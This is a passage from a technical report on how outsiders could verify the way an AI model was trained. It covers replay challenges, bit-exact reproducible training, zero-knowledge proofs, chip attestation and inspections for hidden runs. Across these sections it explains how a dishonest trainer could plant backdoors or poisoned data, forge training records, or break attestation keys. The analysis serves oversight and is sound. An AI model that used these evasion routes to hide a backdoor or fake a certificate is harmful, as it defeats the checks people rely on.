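Hashing billions of weights at every step would take too long, so the software first compresses them with a projection. It multiplies the weights in each row of a weight matrix by fixed random numbers and adds up the products, does this several times with different random numbers, and hashes the sums. For a simplified example, take a row of four weights and these two sums:

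- w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄
- w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + 4w₄

To keep both sums the same, a cheat has to change at least three weights, for instance by adding 1 to w₁, subtracting 2 from w₂ and adding 1 to w₃. With 500 sums, the cheat would have to change at least 501 weights in any altered row. Any change that leaves the fingerprint unchanged therefore affects many weights, which makes it easier to find by checking individual weights at random.

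The fingerprints tie each step to the next, but they do not show that the trainer computed the update within a step honestly. Replay challenges check this. After a step is recorded, the software derives a random number from it, and this number triggers a challenge in 1% of cases. The software then reruns the step with the training code that the trainer committed to beforehand, and compares the new weight fingerprint, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the originals. The trainer cannot know whether a step will be challenged until it has committed to the result.

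The trainer does all of this on its own machines. The verifier only has to read the record, which an ordinary processor can do, and can also check whether the recorded data included a particular passage. For a model with 2 billion parameters on two chips, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This is an improvement over saving and transferring full checkpoints.

Repeating parts of a run doesn't reliably catch a single bad batch. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the software caught harmful amounts of added, removed or replaced data almost every time, but they had spread the changes evenly over the run. When 1% of steps are challenged, their security proof still allows at least a 99% chance that one dishonest step passes. They say a cheat would need about 100 full training runs on average to get past the challenges. That is wrong for a trainer with one bad step, who would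 succeed on the first attempt 99 times out of 100.

Another weak point in the scheme is that the trainer controls the computer that produces the record. Liu and Sharma therefore put the secret signing keys inside an obfuscated program, whose code is scrambled to make it hard to understand. They assume that the trainer cannot alter this program, imitate it or extract its code. If that assumption is wrong, a trainer could sign a completely invented record. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace the assumption, but would be slower.

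Liu and Sharma tested the software with an AI agent rather than a full security audit. They gave the software to an agent running the Chinese model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours, but this is little reassurance against a company that can study the program for months on its own machines.

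## Making training repeatable to the last bit

If every machine produced exactly the same numbers, a verifier who repeats part of a run would no longer need a tolerance that an attacker can exploit. The verifier could hash its own result and compare it with the recorded hash, and a single wrong bit in the weights would expose a false step.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

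A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors. How it combines their results depends on the chip, the software and the size of the job. Some programs add each partial result as soon as it arrives, so even the same chip can give different answers from one run to the next.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe three other causes:

- Fused operations. A chip can compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, or multiply and add separately and round twice. With three digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 is 0.0029 in one operation. If the chip first rounds the product from 1.5129 to 1.51, the answer is 0.
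- Tiny numbers. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero. Ordinary processors and Nvidia's graphics chips keep them by default.
- Random draws. As noted earlier, the same seed can produce different numbers on different chips.

Changing the number of chips can also change the result, because most software that loads training data then distributes the examples differently. *Zephon* (2026) presents a data loader that avoids this. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on 8, 16, 32 and 64 chips. With an ordinary loader, the training loss followed a different curve each time. With Zephon, every run read identical batches, and the average difference between the curves was 5.84 times smaller. The remaining difference was presumably because the chips still added numbers in different orders.

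These differences grow during the training of language models too. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares two training runs of a 150-million-parameter model, both with the same seed, code and settings. After 7,500 steps, the two models were 1.12 apart by the paper's measure, while models trained with different seeds were 1.41 apart.

A tolerance can hide accidents as well as cheating. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in which a faulty program corrupted a few numbers on one chip. At first the loss changed by only 0.00001. Engineers spent five days looking for the cause without success. When the fault recurred, they found it in about 15 minutes by comparing exact fingerprints of intermediate results with those from a good run.

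### Making every machine do the same arithmetic

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which is meant to give the same result every time on the same machine. A verifier with different chips needs more than that. Gensyn, the company behind *OPEN-1B*, wrote a software library called RepOps that gives identical bits on ordinary processors and on Nvidia and Apple graphics chips. Its training system combines four remedies:

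- It fixes the order of every sum, including sums across chips. Any order will do if every machine uses it, and it need not be slow. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, note that a balanced order still lets a chip do many additions at once. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven rounds, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, takes three.
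- It fixes the rounding. RepOps never fuses multiplication and addition, and it sets tiny numbers to zero on every chip because Apple's chips do so anyway.
- It uses a counter-based generator, like those described earlier, so the thousandth random number is the same however many processors share the work.
- It puts the data in order before dividing them among the chips. With 48 chips, chip 4 reads passage 100. With 36 chips, chip 28 reads it, but the passage still belongs to the same training step.

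*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier method that lets each chip add in its own order. The trainer and verifier both compute with extra digits and then round to the intended precision, which usually removes the differences between their results. The results still differ when the two numbers fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if they are rounding to whole numbers and the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 while the verifier's gets 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded numbers close to a boundary, and the verifier follows the record. The verifier should do so only where its own number is also close to the boundary, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could record false roundings.

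With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of two small models, the larger with 117 million parameters, on three types of Nvidia chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced RepOps, points out two drawbacks. Nothing guarantees that the differences stay within the extra digits, and for GPT-2 the trainer had to store 18 MB of rounding decisions per step, which would come to about 1.5 TB over 85,000 steps. The paper also acknowledges that the method slowed training by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, less than RepOps did.

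### Open-1B

In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that it trained with RepOps from start to finish. Gensyn used six servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The run took 29.5 days and processed 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. It stopped several times, and each restart repeated some steps from an earlier checkpoint, so Gensyn could compare the new hashes with the old ones.

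The training program hashed the model's complete state after every step. Gensyn published these hashes, the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat a single step on a consumer graphics card, a Mac or an ordinary processor. The audit program works through the shares of all 48 chips one after another and adds the results in the order the cluster used. To check a step between two published checkpoints, the auditor first has to replay the steps since the earlier one.

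Gensyn says reproducible training takes about five times as long as training with optimized PyTorch, the standard training software. That figure excludes the hashing and compares 8-bit arithmetic in RepOps with more precise 16-bit arithmetic in PyTorch. The table gives the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, with the slowdown relative to PyTorch in brackets.

| Software | Tokens per second, one node | Tokens per second, six nodes |
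|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| RepOps, 8-bit, no hashing | 42,100 (6.8×) | 217,500 (5.2×) |
| RepOps, 8-bit, hash at every step | 40,000 (7.2×) | 169,400 (6.7×) |
| RepOps, 16-bit, no hashing | 23,600 (12.2×) | 129,100 (8.8×) |

The real run hashed every step, so it was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch, which could have processed the same data in about four days. The gap is smaller on six nodes mainly because the cluster's slow network slowed PyTorch, so the gap might widen again on a faster network. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing delay by computing the hashes on the graphics chips.

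Earlier tests of RepOps found a much smaller slowdown. Arun and colleagues reported that it added 67% to the time for training a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a single A100 chip. But they used 32-bit arithmetic both with and without RepOps, and the fastest circuits on modern chips are built for fewer bits, which probably explains much of the difference.

The slow training also lowered the model's quality. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model trained on ten times as much text. In Gensyn's comparison, 8-bit arithmetic also made Open-1B slightly worse at predicting text than the same design in 16-bit PyTorch.

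Gensyn writes that the run's final hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained as declared. The hash proves this only if people repeat the steps, and there appears to be no public count of how many steps outsiders have checked. At the measured speed, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and 2.4 years to repeat the whole run. Gensyn wants many volunteers to share the work, but someone will have to assign the steps. If volunteers chose steps at random, they would still miss about 37% of them after 80,957 checks, which is the number of steps in the run.

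Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the result. It markets a product for running models reproducibly, described in *Introducing REE*, and calls RepOps proprietary. An audit would be more convincing if someone else wrote a second program that followed the same rules and reached the same hashes. Gensyn also chose the seed itself. It used 42, a common choice among programmers, so it probably didn't search for a convenient value, but taking the seed from a public randomness beacon would have removed the doubt with almost no extra effort.

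### Settling a dispute by repeating one operation

Exact repeatability also lets a verifier with very little computing power judge between two parties with a lot of it. In Verde, the system by Arun and colleagues, a client gives two companies the same starting weights, data, code and settings. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds out who is wrong:

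1. Both companies send hashes of checkpoints from the run. The referee finds the last pair that matches and the first that doesn't. The companies repeat the training between those two points, recording checkpoints more often, until they have found the first step on which they disagree.
2. For that step, both companies send a hash for every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Each hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ.
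3. If the companies agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee recomputes that one operation. If they disagree about the inputs or about which operation comes next, the referee can settle it from the agreed model design or with a Merkle membership proof.

For a run of about 85,000 steps, a search that halves the range each time needs 17 rounds. Verde needs fewer because the companies send many hashes at once. If each round divides the range into 20 parts, four rounds narrow it to a single step, and each company has to repeat about 5% of its training. With 100 parts, the search takes three rounds and the companies repeat about 1%, but for a model with 8 billion parameters their stored checkpoints grow from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

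The referee's single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. This process would not work with ordinary training software, because two honest companies would get different results after the first step or two.

The referee accepts the honest result if at least one company is honest, but if both submit the same false result, it accepts that too because there is no dispute. To use Verde for a training certificate, someone other than the trainer would need the data and enough computing power to repeat the run. Any group with enough chips could do this for Open-1B, because the data are public. The developer of a leading commercial model would have to trust the second party with its data, and the companies best equipped to repeat the run are its competitors.

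Under an exact check, an honest trainer can also lose a dispute because its hardware is faulty. Zhou and colleagues found 21 machines that silently produced wrong numbers, though all had passed the manufacturers' health checks. A trainer could protect itself by recomputing some steps on other machines during training, and the rules for certificates should let it openly correct any errors it finds.

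### Whether the largest runs could bear the cost

Opinions differ on whether exact repeatability is practical for the largest models. Zhou and colleagues consider it too costly for ByteDance to make every part of its training system deterministic, and they warn that a single software update can break determinism. They cite Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM as an exception. Google could resume PaLM's training from any checkpoint and get identical bits, but only by carefully controlling all its hardware and software.

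*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is the best recent evidence that a very large training run can be deterministic without slowing down much. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote deterministic software for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model trained on 33 trillion tokens. When a chip computes gradients, for example, each of its processors adds up its own results, and the program then combines these totals in a fixed order rather than as they arrive. DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall figure.

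Other measurements make this plausible. Attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another, slows down considerably when made deterministic. According to *DASH* (2026), the standard deterministic method slows the computation of attention's gradients by up to 37.9%, and better scheduling makes that method up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a maximum loss of 25% for a newer version of the same software. These losses affect only one part of training. If it normally takes a fifth of the time, a 37.9% loss of speed makes the whole run about 12% longer. Yang and colleagues fixed the order of addition in 27 tests of other common operations, and 19 of them stayed within 10% of the original speed.

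DeepSeek does not report identical bits on different types of chip, and Open-1B was so slow because it had to achieve this. At Open-1B's slowdown, a training run that normally costs $100 million would cost $670 million. For the largest models, it is therefore much cheaper for the verifier to use the same type of chip and the same software as the trainer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that different chips of the same type gave identical results without any special settings, as long as the software, the number format and the division of work between chips stayed the same. But it tested only finished models. In training, most of the variation comes from computing the slopes, so a verifier would still need deterministic software like DeepSeek's.

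A verifier who relies on matching hardware also has to keep the old chips and software working for as long as anyone may question the certificate. Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update alone can change the bits, so the record must specify the software down to the chip's driver.

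## Cryptographic proofs that training was done as stated

A verifier who repeats training steps needs the trainer's data and checkpoints. A zero-knowledge proof of training lets the trainer keep both secret. The trainer publishes commitments to the data and the final weights, along with a proof. The proof is a file of numbers that the trainer could not feasibly have produced unless the stated program turns that data into those weights. The verifier runs a short calculation on the file and learns that the claim is true, but nothing else about the data or the weights.

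*ZKBoost* (2026), which presents such proofs for a method that combines many small decision trees, lists three requirements:

1. Completeness. An honest trainer's proof always passes.
2. Knowledge soundness. A trainer whose proof passes must actually have a dataset and a model that the program derives from it.
3. Zero knowledge. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

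Most practical systems are also succinct, meaning that checking the proof is much faster than running the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that the cryptocurrency industry often uses "zero-knowledge" for proofs that are only succinct. Such a proof might expose the training data.

### One gradient step as a set of equations

The trainer first writes the training program as equations. In the one-weight model from earlier, the first step starts at w = 1 and uses the example x = 2, y = 6. It consists of four equations:

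- Prediction: p = w × x, which gives 2.
- Error: e = p − y, which gives −4.
- Slope: g = 2 × e × x, which gives −16.
- Update: w′ = w − 0.05 × g, which gives 1.8.

The trainer commits to all seven values and must convince the verifier that they satisfy the equations. If it claims that w′ is 1.9, at least one equation fails, whatever it claims for p, e and g.

Each training step of a large model involves a huge number of equations, so the verifier checks them together. Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be the amounts by which the equations fail. After the trainer has committed to its values, the verifier picks a random number t and asks for the sum r₁ + r₂t + r₃t² + …. If the step was done correctly, every r is zero and so is the sum. If even one r is not zero, a sum with a trillion terms can equal zero for fewer than a trillion values of t. These systems typically use whole numbers that wrap around at a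 prime with about 255 bits, which leaves more than 10⁷⁶ possible values of t. An incorrect step therefore passes with a probability below 1 in 10⁶⁴. The commitments have an algebraic structure that lets the trainer prove what the sum is without revealing the separate values.

For matrix multiplications, many systems use a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole table of numbers to a claim about one random point. Each round halves the table, so a table with a billion entries takes 30 rounds. Exponentials and similar functions are hard to write as additions and multiplications, so the trainer instead shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

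Proof systems usually do simpler arithmetic on whole numbers, storing 1.8 as 1,800, for example, because proving every rounding that ordinary training software performs would take many more equations. The proof then covers the weights that this simpler arithmetic produces. A trainer who trains with ordinary software and proves a whole-number version of the run has therefore certified a slightly different model from the one they trained.

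### Joining the steps

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, presented a system called Kaizen that combines the steps of a run into one proof. It relies on recursive composition, in which each new proof also covers the previous one:

1. The first proof covers the step from w = 1 to 1.8.
2. The second covers the step from 1.8 to 2.28, and shows that the first proof passes the verifier's check.
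3. The third covers the step from 2.28 to 2.568, and shows that the second proof passes.

The trainer can chain the proofs of successive training steps because checking a proof is a short calculation, which the trainer can write as equations and add to those of the next step. The verifier checks only the last proof, which stays the same size however long the run was. Each step must also include evidence, such as a Merkle membership proof, that its batch came from the committed data in the committed order.

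### What the proofs cost

The earlier paper *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg and colleagues, 2023) introduced a formal definition of these proofs. General-purpose proof systems could already handle any model in theory, but were far too slow. Garg and colleagues combined them with a technique in which the trainer simulates a computation shared among several imaginary parties, then reveals what some of them saw.

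The newest system for language models, from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proves how well the finished model scores on a piece of text, but does not prove the training. The table gives the figures collected by Liang and colleagues, who reran the 2023 system and took Kaizen's figures from its paper.

| System | Model and number of weights | What one proof covers | Time to commit | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
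|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,000 | The whole run | 62 min | 10 min | 30 s | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images), 10.1 million | One training step | 3.6 min | 14.7 min | 0.13 s | 1.6 MB |
| zkLLMPoT | OPT (text), 1.3 billion | One evaluation on 512 tokens | 2.9 min | 59 s | 0.43 s | 18 MB |
| zkLLMPoT | Qwen2.5 (text), 1.5 billion | One evaluation on 512 tokens | 3.4 min | 42 s | 0.42 s | 21 MB |

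The fastest reported proofs of actual training steps come from *zkDL* (2023), which took less than a second to prove each step for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 examples. That is hundreds of times faster than Kaizen at about the same size, but the comparison is rough because Kaizen's network, VGG-11, reuses many of its weights for each picture, so a step takes more arithmetic.

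None of these systems has proved the training of a language model, but their speeds allow a rough estimate of how long it would take. The work is proportional to the number of weight-token pairs. A run on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4, has about 3.3 × 10²⁴ pairs if each token passes through 100 billion weights. zkDL handled 640 million pairs a second, if each example counts as a token. Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds to evaluate a model with 13 billion weights on 512 tokens, or 51 billion pairs a second. A training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as an evaluation, which reduces that speed to 17 billion. The table assumes that both speeds are for one chip, and that a chip in ordinary training does 400 trillion useful operations a second, with six operations per pair.

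| Task | Chip-years | Time with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1,600 | 6 days |
| Proving it at zkLLMPoT's speed | 6 million | 60 years |
| Proving it at zkDL's speed | 160 million | 1,600 years |

The proof would thus take roughly 4,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as the training, whereas Open-1B's exactly repeatable training took less than seven times as much as ordinary training. The lower figure is probably too low because Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation separately, on made-up numbers, and added up the results. Neither estimate includes the computation needed to join the steps. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

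Proofs are more practical for short fine-tuning runs. At the speed in the first table, one chip would take about four days to prove that someone fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on a million tokens. Many trainers could afford that, and the proof would cover a stage of training at which planting a hidden loyalty takes few resources.

### Proving only that the result is good

Proving that a finished model performs well takes the same amount of work however long the training took. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff developed a theory of such proofs in 2021. In their setting, a verifier with a few labelled examples exchanges messages with a trainer who has many and may lie. The verifier must either reject or end up with a model whose error is at most ε above that of the best model in an agreed class. How the trainer found the model doesn't matter. They proved that for one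 class of models, the verifier needs far fewer examples than it would need to learn the model itself, but for another class it needs almost as many.

zkLLMPoT applies a similar idea to language models, although it checks a model's score against an agreed range instead of comparing it with the best possible model:

1. The verifier chooses a measure, such as the model's prediction error, and a range of acceptable scores.
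2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The verifier chooses the test texts.
4. The trainer proves what the committed model scores on them.

The order matters, because a trainer who saw the texts first could tune the model to them.

A good average score provides almost no evidence about how a model behaves on rare planted inputs. For example, a model could turn malicious whenever a prompt contains a particular random password of 20 letters and digits. There are about 7 × 10³⁵ such passwords, so even if every test prompt contained a random one, the backdoor would add practically nothing to the measured error. The network that Collins and colleagues backdoored would also have passed an accuracy test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

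### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a proof of the whole training run covers only the relation between the commitments. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the trainer certifies a claim about the model relative to a committed dataset that the verifier can't access. The proof is still valid if 250 of the committed documents are poisoned, and the verifier can't look for them because the data is secret, which is what makes the proof attractive to the trainer. The trainer could also prove that every document passes a public filter, but running the filter inside the proof would take more computation, and the trainer could design the poisoned documents to pass it.

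The proof doesn't restrict the seed either, unless the stated program takes it from a source the trainer cannot control. It also doesn't expose the invented record from earlier, in which w starts at its final value, because that record satisfies the equations too.

The verifier also has to judge whether the stated program is safe. If the program contains a line that plants a backdoor, the proof shows that the trainer executed that line correctly. Even without such a line, honest training can produce a flawed model, as it did in Agarwal's threshold example.

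### The assumptions behind the proofs

These proofs are sound only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. zkLLMPoT commits to each number w by computing w × G + r × H, where r is random and G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Nobody is supposed to know the number k for which H = k × G, and finding it is called the discrete logarithm problem. A trainer who knew k could replace w with any other value v without changing the commitment, by adding (w − v) / k to r. The trainer could then commit to one model and prove things about another. According to Liang and colleagues, a false claim passes with a probability of about 1 in 2¹²⁷ if discrete logarithms are hard to compute.

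Most systems also use a hash function outside the Merkle tree. They replace the verifier's random t with a hash of everything the trainer has committed to, so that anyone can check the proof later without exchanging messages with the trainer. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that this can fail in a popular family of proof systems built on sumcheck. For any hash function, they could rewrite a program into an equivalent one for which the verifier accepts a false output, so the verifier should not let the trainer write the equations.

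In December 2026, some of these assumptions came into doubt. US agencies announced on December 2 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, and that the post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. They did not name any affected algorithm. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), NIST (2026) did not name one either.

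For the three kinds of cryptography that matter to training certificates, the public evidence is as follows.

No official statement names a hash function as affected. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions, which offers some indirect reassurance. But SLH-DSA relies on somewhat weaker properties of those functions than a commitment does, so it doesn't prove that SHA-256 commitments are safe.

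In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. The National Security Agency tells operators to look for signatures that use such curves, and for "pairing-based cryptography", which mostly relies on curves of that strength. zkLLMPoT uses one such curve, BLS12-381. Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a widely used curve, was broken. None of this is official, but it is enough reason not to base a new certificate on these curves alone.

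**Lattices.** Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's published work on lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, describes that work as a quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Against NIST's standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. The results strengthen the case that problems on lattices without that structure are hard to solve. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues rely on these unstructured lattices, so verifiers have gained no new way to find the backdoors.

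More such findings are likely. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already reported in July that an AI model helped weaken HAWK, a newer signature scheme that no production system used.

If someone breaks the elliptic curve behind a commitment, the trainer can later claim that it had committed to different data. Publishing a SHA-256 hash of the same data and weights on the same day is an easy precaution, because the trainer would also have to match the hash. Future certificates could use proof systems called STARKs, which rely only on hash functions but usually produce larger proofs.

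## Evidence from the hardware that did the training

Proving a large training run cryptographically would take thousands of times as much computation as the training itself. Attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which code or data it processed, requires far less computation, because the chip trains as usual and only adds some hashing, encryption and a signature. But the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip, and the chip's secrets must stay inaccessible to its owner, who may want to forge its statements.

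### How a chip attests to what it ran

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the process on NVIDIA's graphics chips:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each chip. It also issues a certificate, which confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change loads the firmware, the chip's built-in software, and checks NVIDIA's signature on it. The chip mixes its secret with hashes of the firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would give a different key.
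3. The chip lists the hashes of its firmware and settings in a report and signs it with the attestation key.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate to the attestation key, asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them, and checks the signature. It then compares the hashes with NVIDIA's list of approved values and rejects the chip if any of them differ.

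The result is good evidence that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it doesn't cover the training program. The server's main processor can attest to the program. In Intel's version, for example, the processor isolates a virtual machine in encrypted memory and signs a hash of the software it started with.

A trainer could use this to certify training by running the training program inside the sealed machine. The program would hash the data, the seed and the final weights, and the processor would sign those hashes together with the hash of the program. For the first step of the one-weight model, the signed statement would cover the program, the example x = 2, y = 6, the starting weight 1 and the result 1.8. The verifier would not have to repeat the step or see the data. Someone would still have to read the program, as with a cryptographic proof.

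### What confidential computing costs

Chip makers sell these features as confidential computing, mainly to cloud customers who want to hide their data and models from the company that runs the servers. In this mode, the chips encrypt everything they send to each other, which can slow training down a lot. At each training step, the chips usually add up the gradients they have computed by passing pieces of the sum around a ring. With four chips, each chip sends six pieces per sum, and every piece must be encrypted, decrypted and checked.

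In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training steps on four chips took 8.68 times as long on average in this mode. Steps for GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, took 41.6 times as long because the software sent many small messages. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced that to 3.03 times.

NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips do much better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with and without the protection. They measured a cost of 1–3% for running well-configured language models and the following for training on eight chips:

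| Model | Time per step, normal | Time per step, confidential | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, of which each token uses only some | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they measured speed but did not test security. Their figures cover only one server, whereas the largest training runs use thousands. In confidential mode, a Blackwell chip cannot send data straight to the network. The data must pass through the main processors at both ends, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much that slows training. A new hardware standard should eventually bring network cards inside the protected area.

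NVIDIA is also extending the protection to more chips. VentureBeat reports that at the CES trade show in January 2026, the company announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack with 72 graphics chips and 36 main processors that encrypts all the links between them. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* product page, NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance for confidential computing but gives no figure for training across many racks.

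### A certificate for a fine-tuning run

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a working demonstration built by the startup Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most servers.

A TPM keeps hashes in special registers. Software can only add entries to a register, and each time it does, the TPM replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new entry together. Removing an earlier entry would require restarting the machine. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and important system files. AICert then adds hashes of the fine-tuning settings, the data and the finished weights, and the TPM signs the result. Anyone with the data can hash them and check that the hashes match.

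The demonstration works only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data that are publicly available online. It also uses a virtual TPM supplied by Microsoft's software, so the verifier has to trust Microsoft too. As of July 2024, no outsider had audited AICert. Aguirre and Millet concede that the project does not address poisoned data, so they go too far when they write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors.

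### When the owner attacks the chip

A cloud customer can choose a provider with well-guarded buildings, but a verifier who suspects the trainer can't rely on physical security, because the trainer owns the building and can open the servers.

In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that recovered keys Intel's processors use to sign attestations. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's main processor and its memory and observes the encrypted traffic. They also showed that someone with such keys could make work on NVIDIA's chips look protected when it was not. A trainer could use the same keys to sign a statement about a training run that never took place. BadRAM, another attack presented in 2025, used a tampered memory module to get around AMD's protections.

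AMD issued a firmware update against BadRAM. In response to TEE.fail, Intel and AMD said that their products aren't designed to stop this kind of physical attack. NVIDIA replied that physical security measures reduce the risk. These are fair answers to a cloud customer, but they don't help a verifier unless someone other than the trainer guards the servers.

The verifier also depends on NVIDIA for the root certificate, the revocation service and the list of approved hashes. A government that distrusts the United States may not accept that. NVIDIA has not published the full design, so outsiders must work it out by experiment. Gu and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the server can see and change some of the information that accompanies encrypted commands to the chip, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They also found 1,042 control fields on the H100 chip that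 returned values in confidential mode, and asked NVIDIA to explain what the fields do.

### Was there any other training?

Even a perfect attestation covers only the chips that produced it. A trainer could certify a run on 10,000 chips and use 100 others for a second run it wants to hide. Every entry in the training record would be true, but the record would not reveal the second run.

If a verifier has repeated every step from a seed the trainer didn't choose, a hidden run cannot have changed the certified weights directly. It could still have produced a disloyal teacher model that wrote some of the training data, or helped the trainer find effective poisoned documents. It could also have produced another model that the company secretly uses in place of the certified one.

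Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to search for such runs (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022):

1. The firmware of every large AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The trainer keeps a training record of each run, which inspectors can check by repeating parts of it.
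3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read their logs. The trainer has to show which declared run each snapshot came from, and a snapshot that fits none of them reveals a hidden run.
4. Governments track chip sales, so that inspectors know which chips exist.

In one of Shavit's examples, an operator has 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors would need to make 771 inspections a year, or about 64 a month. If every chip in the run has saved a snapshot of it, each inspection has a 0.314% chance of catching the run, so the chance that all 771 miss is (1 − 0.00314)^771, or about 9%. If the operator hid the same run among a million chips, about ten times as many inspections would be needed. For chips worldwide, Shavit estimates 232,000 samples and 232 inspectors.

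That is a small workforce for policing very large training runs. Inspections are much less useful against a secret loyalty, because someone could instill one by fine-tuning a small model on a single chip. With 771 inspections, the chance of picking that chip among 100,000 is less than 1%, and a run of a few hours might end before the chip saves a snapshot.

The trainer could also use chips that don't log anything. Chips already in use would need a firmware update, if their hardware allows one, or some other form of monitoring. Other chips, such as smuggled ones, may be missing from the inspectors' list, and inspectors would not sample those however many logs they read. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

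*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design that also addresses physical attacks. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that would monitor everything going in and out. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the signing key and could permanently disable the chip. The design would be public, so that rival countries could check it. The second processors could combine their records into a claim such as "nobody has trained a model above this size on these chips", without revealing anything else.

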